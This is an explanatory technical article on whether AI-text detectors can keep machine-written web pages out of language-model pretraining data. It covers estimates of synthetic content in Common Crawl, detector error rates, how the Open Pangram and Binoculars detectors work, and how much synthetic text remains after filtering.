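# Do language models defeat the filters that keep AI-written text out of training data?

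## How synthetic text returns to training data, and three ways a filter can fail

Large language models learn to write from text on the web, and a growing part of that text now comes from language models. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. Developers who do not want to train on this synthetic text can run an AI-text detector over their data and delete what it flags. They usually want to avoid model collapse, the loss of diversity and accuracy that researchers see when they train models repeatedly on the output of earlier models. A detector that works once may not keep working, because models trained on the filtered text produce new pages that the next filter also has to catch.

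### From a web crawl to a training corpus

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model processes a very large body of text and adjusts its parameters to predict the next token, which is usually a word or part of a word. Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant and gives it much of its characteristic style. Detector-based filtering applies to the pretraining text.

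Most of that text comes from the web. Some companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, run their own crawlers, but *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) points out that this is expensive at scale. Many developers start instead from the public archive of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes a new snapshot of the web about once a month. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Common Crawl, 2026) lists 2.14 billion pages collected in two weeks, with 0.7 billion addresses that no earlier crawl had visited.

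A raw snapshot needs processing before it can be used as training text. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives document counts for most of the processing steps. The developers took 104 Common Crawl snapshots, the last from the end of 2024, and extracted the text by stripping away page code, menus and other boilerplate. They then removed spam and adult sites, documents of extreme length, and pages full of symbols or repeated text, and used a language classifier to keep only English. These steps cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion.

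Deduplication came next. Exact copies are easy to find, but for near-copies developers commonly use MinHash, which breaks each document into short overlapping runs of words, computes a compact fingerprint from them and compares the fingerprints instead of the whole texts. Penedo and colleagues used runs of five words and set the method to find documents at least 75% alike. Removing exact copies, near-copies and repeated passages left Olmo 3's pool at 9.7 billion documents. From each cluster of near-copies, the developers kept the version with the latest crawl date. So if a site owner had a chatbot lightly polish an old page, deduplication would keep the polished version and discard the original.

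The last step before mixing is quality filtering. A small classifier, trained to separate a chosen set of good examples from ordinary web text, scores every document, and developers favour those with high scores. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) treat this step as the key to a good corpus. Web pages supply 76% of the 5.93 trillion tokens in Olmo 3's final mixture, and nearly all the rest come from academic papers, code and mathematics.

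None of these steps tests whether a person wrote the page. The spam and repetition rules will remove some machine-written pages, but a fluent article can pass them all. A detector is therefore an additional step, and it makes sense to run it late in the sequence, since scoring 9.7 billion documents takes much less compute than scoring 252.6 billion.

### The loop

People publish text that language models write, such as product descriptions, news summaries and forum answers, and the next web crawl collects those pages. If the developer of the next model uses a detector, the detector determines which of the pages stay in the corpus. Visokay and colleagues conclude that earlier language models increasingly shape the style and conventions of newer ones.

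Some sorting happens before crawlers collect the text. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, stresses that people choose which drafts to publish and that ranking and moderation systems then promote or bury them, so later models learn from a selected part of earlier models' output.

Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026) formalize this loop in *Learning from Synthetic Data*. The first model trains on data from the true source. Each later round adds new examples, which carry the previous model's answer with probability α and the true answer otherwise, and the next model trains on all the examples collected so far. Much of the earlier theory studied the case α = 1, where every new example after the first round carries the previous model's answer. For the web, α is somewhere between 0 and 1, and many models contribute text at once.

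Amin and colleagues assume that the learner cannot tell where any single example came from. A filter is meant to supply some of that information. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) adds a filter to this kind of loop, using a detector that estimates how likely each text is to be machine-generated. *SynthSentry* (2026) also assumes that the origin of the text is unknown and treats any large crawl as contaminated to an unknown degree, but it scores a whole corpus at a time.

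### Incidental and deliberate synthetic text

The pages in this loop are incidental synthetic text. People published them for their own purposes, and the pages enter the corpus without a label. The developer does not know which model wrote them, what instructions it was given, or whether anybody checked the result.

Developers also add synthetic text on purpose, and in large amounts. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, call it a standard component of training and connect its rise to the limited supply of usable web text. The common technique is rephrasing, in which a model rewrites a web page as, for example, a tutorial, a table or a list of questions and answers, while keeping the information. Their own rephrased dataset holds 486 billion tokens. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) distinguishes rephrased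 pages from purely synthetic, textbook-style material.

One corpus can contain both kinds. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model pretrained on about 12.5 trillion tokens. The largest component is general web documents, some collected as late as March 2026, and the additions include synthetic question-and-answer pairs. *It's All Training* (2026) presents SYNTH, a pretraining corpus that is entirely synthetic.

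A developer can consistently filter out machine-written web pages while choosing to train on other machine-written text. The objection is to text that a crawl happens to collect, because nobody controls its amount, source or quality. But a detector responds to style, not purpose, so it has to run on the web pages before they are mixed with the developer's own additions, or it would flag those too. A rephrased dataset that is released openly can also turn up on ordinary websites, where the next crawler will collect it without its label.

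### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector gives each text a score, which is higher the more the text looks like machine output. The user picks a threshold and treats every text that scores above it as synthetic. A filter is a detector plus a rule for deleting or down-weighting the texts it flags.

Take 100 documents, of which models wrote 25 and people wrote 75. At some threshold the filter gives this result:

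| | Deleted | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Human | 3 | 72 | 75 |
| Total | 23 | 77 | 100 |

The catch rate, or true positive rate, is the share of synthetic documents that the detector flags, here 20 of 25, or 80%. The false-flag rate, or false positive rate, is the share of human documents that it flags, here 3 of 75, or 4%. The residual share is what matters for the next model. It is the share of synthetic documents among those that remain, here 5 of 77, or about 6.5%, down from 25% before filtering.

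A stricter threshold might flag 10 synthetic documents and no human ones. The catch rate would fall to 40%, and the residual share would be 15 of 90, or about 17%. A catch rate therefore means little without the false-flag rate at the same threshold.

Researchers usually fix the false-flag rate first. They score texts they know humans wrote and set the threshold so that only a small share cross it. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, did this with scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT and chose a rate of 1%. *Who Writes What* (2025) uses 5%.

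Such low rates come from settings where a false flag harms somebody, such as an author whose paper a journal rejects. In a training corpus, a false flag removes one document, so a curator may accept more of them. But 1% of 9.7 billion documents is still 97 million, and Penedo and colleagues warn that heavy filtering can leave too little text to train on. The losses may also be uneven. Legal, clinical and program texts are naturally regular, which a filter could mistake for a sign of machine generation. *SynthSentry* plans a separate analysis to distinguish the two.

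Many studies also report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen synthetic document scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, with ties counting half. The 100 documents form 25 × 75 = 1,875 such pairs. If the synthetic document scores higher in 1,725 of them, the AUROC is 0.92. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

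The AUROC averages a detector's performance over all thresholds, so it can hide what a curator most needs to know, which is how much synthetic text the detector catches when it flags little human writing. *The Science of Detecting LLM-Generated Texts* (2023) imagines two detectors. Detector A identifies 1% of machine-written texts with certainty and guesses on the rest, while detector B is right 50.5% of the time on everything. Both have the same AUROC, but a curator could use detector A to delete a little synthetic text while losing almost no human writing, and would have no use for detector B. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (2024) therefore asks for the catch rate at a stated false-flag rate as the standard measure.

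### Drift, deliberate evasion and selection

Suppose the filter above catches 20 of 25 documents from this year's model but only 8 of 25 from next year's. The drop has at least three possible explanations, and each calls for a different remedy.

Drift is the simplest. Developers change their data and their post-training, new models write differently from old ones, and a detector built on the old ones misses more. Nobody has to be trying to evade anything. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, count new model releases among the natural shifts that a detector faces, along with gradual change in how people write. Change in human writing can raise the false-flag rate too, and it is awkward to correct for, because recent text that is certainly human has become expensive to obtain. (Riis uses the word "drift" for something else, the chance loss of rare words and phrases when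 models retrain on finite samples.)

Researchers can observe drift by running the same detector, without retraining it, on a series of models given the same prompts. If the catch rate falls even for models whose developers never filtered their data, drift is occurring. Nakajima and Mizuno's design adds a second detector, retrained on text from the version being tested. If retraining restores the catch rate, the new text is still distinguishable from human writing and the old detector was out of date.

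In deliberate evasion, someone rewrites a text, or trains a model, to lower a detector's score. Commercial "humanizer" services offer the rewriting. Ren and colleagues describe the detector's maker as moving first by releasing it. Until the detector is next retrained, an evader can keep editing a text and checking it against the detector until it passes. The people who do this mostly want to get past a teacher, an editor or a search engine and are unlikely to have a pretraining filter in mind, but their pages still end up in the crawl. The evidence for this kind of failure is that a detector catches a model's plain output but misses the same output after rewriting.

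The filter itself causes selection by removing the synthetic documents it catches and leaving those it misses. In the example, the five missed documents were a fifth of the synthetic text before filtering and are all of it afterwards. It is an open question whether a model trained on the filtered corpus picks up whatever made those five hard to recognise, so that the same detector catches less of the model's output.

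Theory gives a reason to expect some effect. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies models that retrain on their own output after somebody has picked the preferred samples. Under its assumptions, retraining raises the average score on whatever standard guided the picking, although the model never has access to that standard. If samples are kept because a detector fails to flag them, rather than because people like them, the model becomes harder to detect without anyone intending it. A web corpus is a much weaker version of this setting. In the example, the five missed documents are mixed with 72 human ones. On the real web, they would come from several different models, and post-training then changes the style again. The effect could be real but too small to measure.

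Only selection strictly involves a model defeating a filter that helped train it. Drift would continue if nobody filtered anything, and evaders can beat a detector that no developer has used on training data. The three are hard to tell apart from outside, though. Companies often guard their data curation methods as trade secrets, as Penedo and colleagues note, so when a detector catches a shrinking share of a commercial model's text, outsiders can't tell whether filtering contributed.

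An experiment can test whether a filter's selection of documents makes a model's output harder to detect. It needs a corpus in which the origin of every document is known, and two models that differ only in which documents were removed from their training text. For one model, the experimenter deletes the 23 documents that the detector flags. For the other, the experimenter deletes 20 synthetic and 3 human documents chosen at random, which leaves the same share of synthetic text. If the same detector then catches less of the first model's output than of the second's, selection is the cause. Comparing the first model with one trained on the unfiltered corpus would not be enough, because removing any synthetic text raises the share of human text, which alone might make a model's writing harder to detect.

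## How much machine-written text web crawls hold, and what pipelines do about it

Web pages aren't labeled as human- or machine-written, so researchers estimate how many are synthetic using the same imperfect detectors that a filter would use. If they know how often a detector errs, they can correct its total count even without knowing which pages it got wrong.

### Correcting a detector's count

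Visokay and colleagues applied this idea to 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots, dated from January 2019 to August 2026. They drew 20,000 domains from each snapshot and random pages from each domain. They sampled heavily linked sites more densely because there are few of them, then reweighted the results to match the whole snapshot. They counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, or about 80 English words. Across the archive, 58% of captured pages are that long.

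Two detectors scored the pages. Open Pangram, a small language model that Pangram Labs trained to recognise machine-written and machine-edited text, scored every page. Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models, scored only the pages that contain English.

Visokay and colleagues measured how often the detectors flag human writing by using the 30 snapshots from before 2022, when the web held so little machine-written text that nearly every flag was a mistake. They had set Open Pangram's threshold to wrongly flag 1% of human test texts. On real English pages the rate was 4.5%, so a curator who trusted the 1% figure would lose more than four times as much human text as planned. On pages that combine English with another language, the rate was 28.5%. The mistakes cluster on particular sites, which suggests that page templates trigger many of them. The researchers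 also ran a commercial detector, Pangram 4, on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, neither of which was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged.

Nobody has a labelled sample of machine-written web pages, so Visokay and colleagues took the catch rate from collections of texts whose origin is known. Open Pangram caught 72% of the fully machine-written English texts in one of these collections, but only 36% of machine-written texts in other languages.

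A detector's known error rates let us estimate the true share of synthetic pages from the share it flags. If a share p of pages is synthetic, and the detector flags a share t of synthetic pages and a share f of human ones, then it flags a share q = t × p + f × (1 − p) of all pages, so p = (q − f) / (t − f). If Open Pangram flags 20% of a set of English pages, with t = 0.72 and f = 0.045, the true share is about 23%, because it misses more synthetic pages than it wrongly flags human ones. If it flags 5%, the true share is below 1%, and about 90% of the flags are errors. Visokay and colleagues use the same logic in a larger statistical model that estimates error rates separately for different kinds of pages and includes the uncertainty in the result.

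The estimate for August 2026 is 23.6% of eligible pages, with a 95% credible interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

The interval understates how uncertain the level is. After 2021, a rise in flags can come from more machine text or from more false flags on human text, and the data cannot fully separate the two. Visokay and colleagues assume that each detector's error rates shifted once, at the end of the control period, and then stayed constant. Under that assumption, the estimate stayed between 22.3% and 24.2% when they changed the model's other settings. Without any shift, it rose to 27.7%, though that version fits the data much worse. When they let the false-flag rate vary between snapshots in a small pilot, the final level was anywhere between 9% and 22%.

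The second detector, Binoculars, flags only 8–13% of the recent English pages that Open Pangram flags, so the estimate depends largely on Open Pangram.

### Why other estimates run from 10% to 35%

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, an essay for the Pew Research Center, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) give a much lower figure. They ran Open Pangram on 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. In the July 2026 sample, 10% of the pages showed significant signs of machine writing or editing.

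Both teams used the same archive and the same detector, one month apart. Comparing only English pages widens the gap between their estimates. Visokay and colleagues put the share at 32.8% for English-only pages and 17.0% for pages with no English, so the figure to compare with Pew's 10% is about 33%.

Part of the gap comes from which pages each team counted. Pew set no minimum length, while Visokay and colleagues left out the 42% of captures with little or no usable text. If none of those captures held machine-written text, 32.8% of eligible pages would be about 19% of all pages. Visokay and colleagues estimate that Open Pangram would flag 13–19% of all English captures if nobody extracted the main text first. Pew's result of 10% is below that range, although they describe the range as bracketing it.

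Detector settings may explain some of the rest. Pew reports the raw share of pages flagged, without correcting for misses or false flags. According to its methodology, Pew chose a threshold that brought Open Pangram's results close to those of a commercial Pangram model. At that threshold, the detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, compared with the 4.5% that Visokay and colleagues measured on English pages. A threshold that flags so few human pages probably also misses more synthetic ones. The two teams may also have cleaned the text differently before running the detector, and nobody has yet run both procedures on the same pages.

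Bestvater and colleagues also looked at pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and found signs of machine writing in a much higher share, 35%. But only 10–15% of pages in a snapshot carry a date in their code, and Pew cautions that these are not a random subset of the web.

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, also arrive at about 35%, using a different method. They sampled pages from the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine for August 2022 to May 2025, using the date the archive first saved each page as a proxy for its publication date. They kept the longest paragraph from each page if it was in English and had at least 100 words. They used a commercial detector, Pangram v3, to classify the paragraphs as human, AI-assisted or AI-generated. By the first half of 2025, pages classed as AI-assisted or AI-generated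 made up as much as 35% of those newly archived.

| Study | Pages counted | Corrected for detector error? | Share with machine-written or machine-edited text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, August 2026 snapshot, at least 500 characters | Yes | 23.6% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages among these | Yes | 32.8% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, July 2026 snapshot | No | 10% |
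| Bestvater and colleagues | Dated pages from after ChatGPT's release | No | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English pages newly archived in early 2025 | No | Up to 35% |

The agreement between the two 35% figures is weaker support than it looks. Pew's figure is an average over everything published from late 2022 to mid-2026 that is still online, while Dolezal and colleagues' figure covers the newest pages at one moment in 2025.

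A snapshot as a whole contains a smaller share of synthetic text than its recent pages do because crawlers also collect old pages, nearly all of which people wrote. If 35% of the pages from after ChatGPT are synthetic and none of the older ones are, an overall share of 10% means that a little under 30% of the snapshot dates from after ChatGPT. The overall share would keep rising even if the share among new pages stopped growing, because new pages keep replacing old ones. The share among new pages may already have stopped growing for some kinds of page. Visokay and colleagues cite work by the firm Graphite, which found a roughly stable share among new English articles from early 2025 to early 2026.

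All three teams depend on detectors from Pangram Labs, which gave two of them free or subsidised use of its software. Those two teams state that the company had no say in their research, but a blind spot shared by Pangram's detectors would still affect every row of the table. Some evidence for the upward trend doesn't depend on any detector. Bestvater and colleagues counted punctuation and stock phrases directly and found that em dashes were about twice as frequent on recently published pages in early 2026 as in early 2023.

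### From pages to training tokens

Models train on tokens, but none of these studies measures the share of tokens that is machine-written. That share can differ from the share of pages, partly because pages vary in length. Visokay and colleagues estimate that in August 2026, machine-written or machine-edited text appeared on 30.2% of pages with at least 300 words, but on only 15.2% of those with fewer than 150. The long pages make up more than half of all eligible pages and hold most of the words, so weighting by words would put the share of text from pages with machine-written or machine-edited text nearer 30% than 24%. The share of words that a machine produced is lower, because a page that a person wrote and a chatbot polished counts in full, even if most of the words are the person's.

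The age of a corpus probably matters more. If the estimated growth was steady, about 11% of pages in a new snapshot were synthetic in January 2025. Olmo 3's web data runs from 2013 to December 2024, so most of its snapshots contain almost no machine-written text. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a model whose web data runs to October 2025, when a new snapshot would have been about 17% synthetic.

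Processing then deletes most of a crawl. If it deletes synthetic and human pages at the same rate, the synthetic share does not change. Otherwise, a starting share p becomes p × r / (p × r + 1 − p), where r is the fraction of synthetic pages kept divided by the fraction of human pages kept. A starting share of 24% rises to 39% if synthetic pages are kept at twice the rate of human ones, and falls to 14% if they are kept at half the rate. Mixing in other sources changes the share again. In a corpus like Olmo 3's, where web pages supply 76% of the tokens, synthetic text that makes up 24% of the web portion makes up 18% of the whole mixture.

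Site owners use a tool called Nepenthes to trap crawlers in a maze of generated nonsense. It chooses words based on which ones tend to follow each other, a much cruder method than a language model's. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examined two crawls that had captured 36 pages of one such maze, searched the more than 443 million documents that the FineWeb corpus keeps from those crawls, and found one maze page. FineWeb's language filter had scored it as English with a confidence of 0.985.

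In a wider test, a reproduced version of the FineWeb pipeline kept 3.0% of the archived maze pages. Although this share is small, the pipelines in the test did not separate defective text from clean text of the same kind. *Anti-AI in the Wild* therefore recommends checking whether content is correct or where it came from.

### What developers do about it

While testing filters for its FineWeb dataset in 2024, Hugging Face noticed that some Common Crawl snapshots made much better training data than others. To investigate, the team trained two 1.8-billion-parameter models for each of 96 snapshots, each on a different random sample of 27 billion tokens from that snapshot, and averaged their benchmark scores. This took more than 60,000 GPU hours. Some snapshots scored far worse than others, for reasons the team could not find. The most recent ones scored well, and the team wondered whether a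 growing amount of synthetic text was part of the reason.

They knew of no foolproof detector, so they counted phrases that ChatGPT often used at the time, including "delve", "rich tapestry" and "as a large language model". If the amount of synthetic text had stayed constant, the frequency of these phrases should have stayed roughly constant too. The frequency held steady until early 2023 and then rose steeply.

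Such a list can show that something has changed, but it cannot clean a corpus, because people also use these words and many chatbot answers contain none of them. The list also becomes less useful over time. Bestvater and colleagues tracked 27 words and phrases typical of AI on pages published after ChatGPT's release, and found about 26 uses per 10,000 words in both the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2026. Over the same two years, the share of .com pages that their detector flagged rose from 3.8% to 9.4%. The word list alone would have suggested that machine writing had levelled off.

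The newest snapshots contained more ChatGPT phrases, and models trained on them scored well on benchmarks, so the Hugging Face team concluded that synthetic text did not seem to do drastic harm and might even help. They left open whether this holds for much larger training runs.

That result is reassuring only about small amounts of synthetic text. The newest snapshot dated from April 2024. Even on .com sites, where synthetic text is most common, Visokay and colleagues put its share at 7.0% in February 2024. The snapshots also differ in many other ways, so an unrelated improvement could hide a small loss from synthetic text.

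Benchmark scores may also fail to show a loss of variety, because a model trained on more AI text might answer test questions just as well despite having seen a narrower range of ideas. Dolezal and colleagues found that pages Pangram v3 classified as AI-generated or AI-assisted were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than the other pages were. They found no statistically significant link between the amount of AI text and factual errors.

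Neither FineWeb's recipe nor the web processing steps in *Olmo 3* include an AI-text detector. The filters in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* include one for prohibited content and one for leftover advertisements, navigation bars and boilerplate. Other developers may run a detector without saying so.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has been unusually open about finding synthetic text in its data. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) states that the company trained its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, only on ordinary web pages and e-books, without deliberately adding synthetic data. But its researchers noticed that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and they acknowledge that the base model may have learned from those models indirectly. They do not say in that passage that they removed the pages.

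Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* links this admission, which DeepSeek repeated in its *Nature* paper, to the later success of the company's reasoning model. DeepSeek built that model by rewarding the base model for correct guesses. This works only if the guesses are already fairly good, and answers from other companies' models may have helped make them so. If so, a developer would have a reason to keep pages containing such answers, because an effective filter would have removed useful worked answers along with the low-grade text.

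An early case of a developer filtering out machine output comes from speech recognition. OpenAI trained its Whisper model on 680,000 hours of audio with matching transcripts from the internet. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, report that older speech recognition systems had produced many of the transcripts they found. They did not want Whisper to learn that style, so they wrote simple rules to find and remove such transcripts. The older systems often left out commas, question marks and paragraph breaks, or wrote everything in capitals or everything in lower case, which people rarely do. Chatbots punctuate well, so a filter for their text has to rely on much subtler signs.

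### Quality classifiers may pull the other way

Most pipelines do score documents for quality, and this step could raise the share of synthetic text. Li and colleagues trained the DataComp-LM classifier with examples of good text from two sources. *GneissWeb* (2025), which reuses the classifier, lists them as high-scoring posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, and OpenHermes-2.5, a collection of instructions and answers. GPT-4 wrote most of OpenHermes-2.5. The classifier judges a page by its words and short word sequences, so it may have learned to give high scores to phrasing common in GPT-4's output as well as to clear explanation.

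The web pages in OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, are the top 10% of a large pool by this classifier's score, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026). With a cutoff that strict, even a modest scoring bias toward chatbot-like prose could noticeably change which pages are included. GneissWeb's developers added a second classifier, trained on examples of good text that include synthetic documents.

Language models can also influence which pages are kept by rating them. For FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, Hugging Face had Meta's Llama 3 model rate about 500,000 web pages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5. They trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings and dropped every page it scored below 3, which removed 92% of the data. If Llama 3 gives higher scores to the tidy, explanatory writing that chatbots produce, the classifier will too, even though no machine-written text served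 as an example of good writing.

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) finds that quality classifiers improve a corpus mainly by removing bad pages, and that the pages they keep do not closely resemble the good examples they were trained on. If that holds for the DataComp-LM classifier, the GPT-4 prose among its training examples may not bring much similar prose into the corpus. But the paper also finds that these classifiers can put too much weight on features unrelated to quality, even when their training examples come straight from the target tasks. Chatbot style could be one of those features.

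Nobody appears to have published the measurement that would settle this, which is r for the classifier alone, measured on human and machine-written pages about the same subjects. If r is above 1, any detector that a developer adds after the classifier receives a pool with a larger share of synthetic text than the original crawl, so each percentage point of the detector's catch rate matters more.

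## What a detector removes when it is used as a filter

Curators can choose between two main kinds of detector. Supervised detectors learn from labelled examples of human and machine text. Zero-shot detectors need no such examples and rely on the probabilities that existing language models give to each word. Visokay and colleagues ran a supervised detector, Open Pangram, and a zero-shot detector, Binoculars, on Common Crawl.

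### A supervised detector: Open Pangram

*EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) describes how Pangram Labs built the detector. They collected reviews, stories, news articles and educational web pages that people had written before large language models were widely used. For each human text, they had GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 2.5 Flash write a matching one. They also had these models edit the human texts, using 303 instructions such as "Make this more descriptive". The training set had 60,000 examples.

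Each example needs a label between 0 (human) and 1 (machine). Thai and colleagues based the label for an edited text on how far the edit had moved it from the original. They used an embedding model to turn each version into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured the cosine distance between the two lists. Distances up to 0.03 get the label 0, distances of 0.15 or more get the label 1, and the label rises linearly in between, so a distance of 0.09 gets 0.5. They then fine-tuned a language model to predict the label from the edited text alone, because the original is not available when the detector is in use.

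The score therefore estimates how much a model changed the text. A score of 0.5 does not mean the page has a 50% chance of being synthetic.

A supervised detector works best on text like its training examples. The strongest EditLens model, with 24 billion parameters, sorted texts into human, edited and machine-written with an F1 score of 0.904 (F1 combines misses and false flags, and 1 is perfect). The score fell to 0.850 on text from Llama 3.3 and to 0.866 on emails, neither of which was in its training data. Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026), in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, trained a separate detector for each combination of seven models, four kinds of text and six prompting methods. The detectors were nearly perfect on text like their training data but substantially worse on other text. Changes in features such as verb tense and pronoun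 use explained some of the losses, but no single feature explained all of them.

Developers can reduce such errors by choosing training examples carefully. *Pangram Text Technical Report* (2024) describes hard negative mining, which means training a first version of the detector and then adding only increasingly difficult examples. For a corpus filter, the most useful additions would be human pages that an earlier version wrongly flagged as AI-written.

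### A zero-shot detector: Binoculars

Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, start from the observation that language models tend to write text that other language models find predictable. For a text of L tokens, the usual measure is the log-perplexity:

log PPL = −(1/L) × Σ log P(xᵢ)

Here P(xᵢ) is the probability a language model assigns to the token at position i, given the tokens before it. Unlikely tokens raise the total, so text that the model predicts poorly has a high value.

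Log-perplexity is a poor detector on its own, because an unusual prompt can make machine text surprising. Hans and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. A detector that never sees the prompt finds "capybara" and "astrophysicist" an unlikely pair, and the text looks human. Binoculars corrects for this with a second quantity, the cross-perplexity:

log X-PPL = −(1/L) × Σᵢ Σᵥ Q(v) × log P(v)

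Q is a second, closely related model, and the inner sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. At each position, the formula gives the surprise that P would register on average if Q chose the next token. It estimates how surprising a machine's continuation would be at that point in the text. The Binoculars score is the ratio of the two:

B = log PPL / log X-PPL

Hans and colleagues use Falcon-7B-Instruct as P and Falcon-7B as Q. Human text scores about 1 on average, and they classify anything below 0.901 as machine-written. The capybara passage had a log-perplexity of 2.20, well above the average for both human and machine text. Its score was 0.73, which implies a cross-perplexity of about 3.0, and Binoculars correctly classified it as machine-written.

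"Spotting LLMs With Binoculars" reports that its detector, Binoculars, caught over 90% of ChatGPT's texts in tests on news, stories and student essays, while flagging 0.01% of human ones. But Binoculars cannot also serve as a quality filter, because it would keep gibberish. Random strings of tokens scored about 1.35, further from the machine range than ordinary human prose.

### How much synthetic text remains

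Let p be the synthetic share of a corpus before filtering, c the catch rate and f the false-flag rate. The filter misses a share 1 − c of the synthetic text, which leaves p(1 − c). It keeps a share 1 − f of the human text, which leaves (1 − p)(1 − f). The residual share is the first amount divided by the sum of both:

residual share = p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

If 24% of the text is AI-written (p), roughly the estimate for August 2026, and the filter wrongly removes 1% of human text (f), a catch rate of 95% reduces the AI-written share of the remaining text to 0.012 / (0.012 + 0.752), or 1.6%. A catch rate of 25% leaves that share at about 19%, and a catch rate of 4% leaves it at about 23%, almost the same as with no filter.

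False flags barely affect how much of the filtered data is AI-written. At a catch rate of 95%, raising the false-flag rate f from 1% to 10% increases the AI-written share only from 1.6% to 1.7%, but the curator loses 10% of the human text instead of 1%. A curator with plenty of text can accept that loss, as long as the lost pages are not all of one kind.

### Measuring false flags on old crawls

Curators can measure how often a detector wrongly flags human text in their own data by using crawls from before ChatGPT, as Visokay and colleagues did. They would extract and clean an old snapshot the same way as the new ones, run the detector on it and count the flags. The measured error rate would be slightly too high, because earlier models such as GPT-2 wrote a few of the old pages.

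The rate depends on the detector and on the type of page, even though Visokay and colleagues had set both English thresholds to the same 1% on benchmark texts:

| Pages from before 2022 | Open Pangram | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| All English-only pages | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| .com sites | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| .edu sites | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| 500–900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |
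| English plus another language | 28.5% | 2.8% |

Pages that combine English with another language (the last row) made up about a quarter of this sample but about two-thirds of Open Pangram's false flags. A curator could use Binoculars for those pages or set a separate threshold for them.

Old crawls cannot show whether people have since begun to write more like chatbots. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram's commercial detector flagged none of the original scientific abstracts from 2013–15 but 14.9% of those from 2023–25. Some of the recent authors probably used a chatbot, so nobody can say how many of the newer flags are mistakes.

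### Catch rates in English and other languages

In Visokay and colleagues' tests, Binoculars caught about as much fully machine-written English text as Open Pangram, 73% against 72%. Both figures come from RAID, a benchmark with text mostly from models of around 2023. The two detectors caught partly different texts, and their false flags on old web pages overlapped no more than chance would predict. A curator could therefore combine them. Starting from 24% synthetic text, the measured rates imply these results for English-only pages:

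| Rule for deleting a page | Catch rate | False-flag rate | Residual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors flag it | 58% | 0.1% | 11.8% |
| Open Pangram flags it | 72% | 4.5% | 8.5% |
| Binoculars flags it | 73% | 3.0% | 8.2% |
| Either detector flags it | 87% | 7.4% | 4.3% |

The figures in the table probably overstate how much adding Binoculars to a filter would help on the current web. Binoculars flags only a small fraction of the recent English pages that Open Pangram flags.

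Both detectors are much weaker outside English. On the benchmark of eight other languages, Open Pangram caught 36% of the machine-written texts and Binoculars caught 15%. If 17% of non-English pages are synthetic and the false-flag rate is 1%, about 12% of the pages left after filtering with Open Pangram would be synthetic, and about 15% with Binoculars. Hans and colleagues suspect that the Falcon models behind Binoculars are too weak in less common languages, and expect a stronger multilingual pair to do better. The commercial Pangram 4 caught 71% of the same texts, so many of the texts that Open Pangram missed were detectable. But over half of the non-English pages in Visokay and colleagues' sample are in languages that none of their validation texts cover, so the catch rate for those pages is unknown.

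Commercial detectors do better on English too. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested three of them in June 2026 on 495 human passages from before 2022 and 297 passages that recent models wrote from a plain prompt. Pangram made no errors. GPTZero missed two machine passages, and Originality.ai missed one but flagged 19 human passages, 16 of them fiction. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), Pangram 4.1 caught 96.7% of fully machine-written documents and had a measured false-flag rate of 0.00%. A filter with those rates would cut the synthetic share of a dataset from 24% to about 1%.

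Epoch AI's test found no false flags in 495 passages. Even if those passages were fully independent, the result would be compatible with a true false-flag rate of up to about 0.6%, or 58 million documents in a pool the size of Olmo 3's. Larger tests suggest that the rate is far lower. In *Pangram 4 Technical Report*, Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues (2026) report that their company's detector has a false-flag rate of 0.0041%, which is consistent with its near-perfect record on Visokay and colleagues' old web pages.

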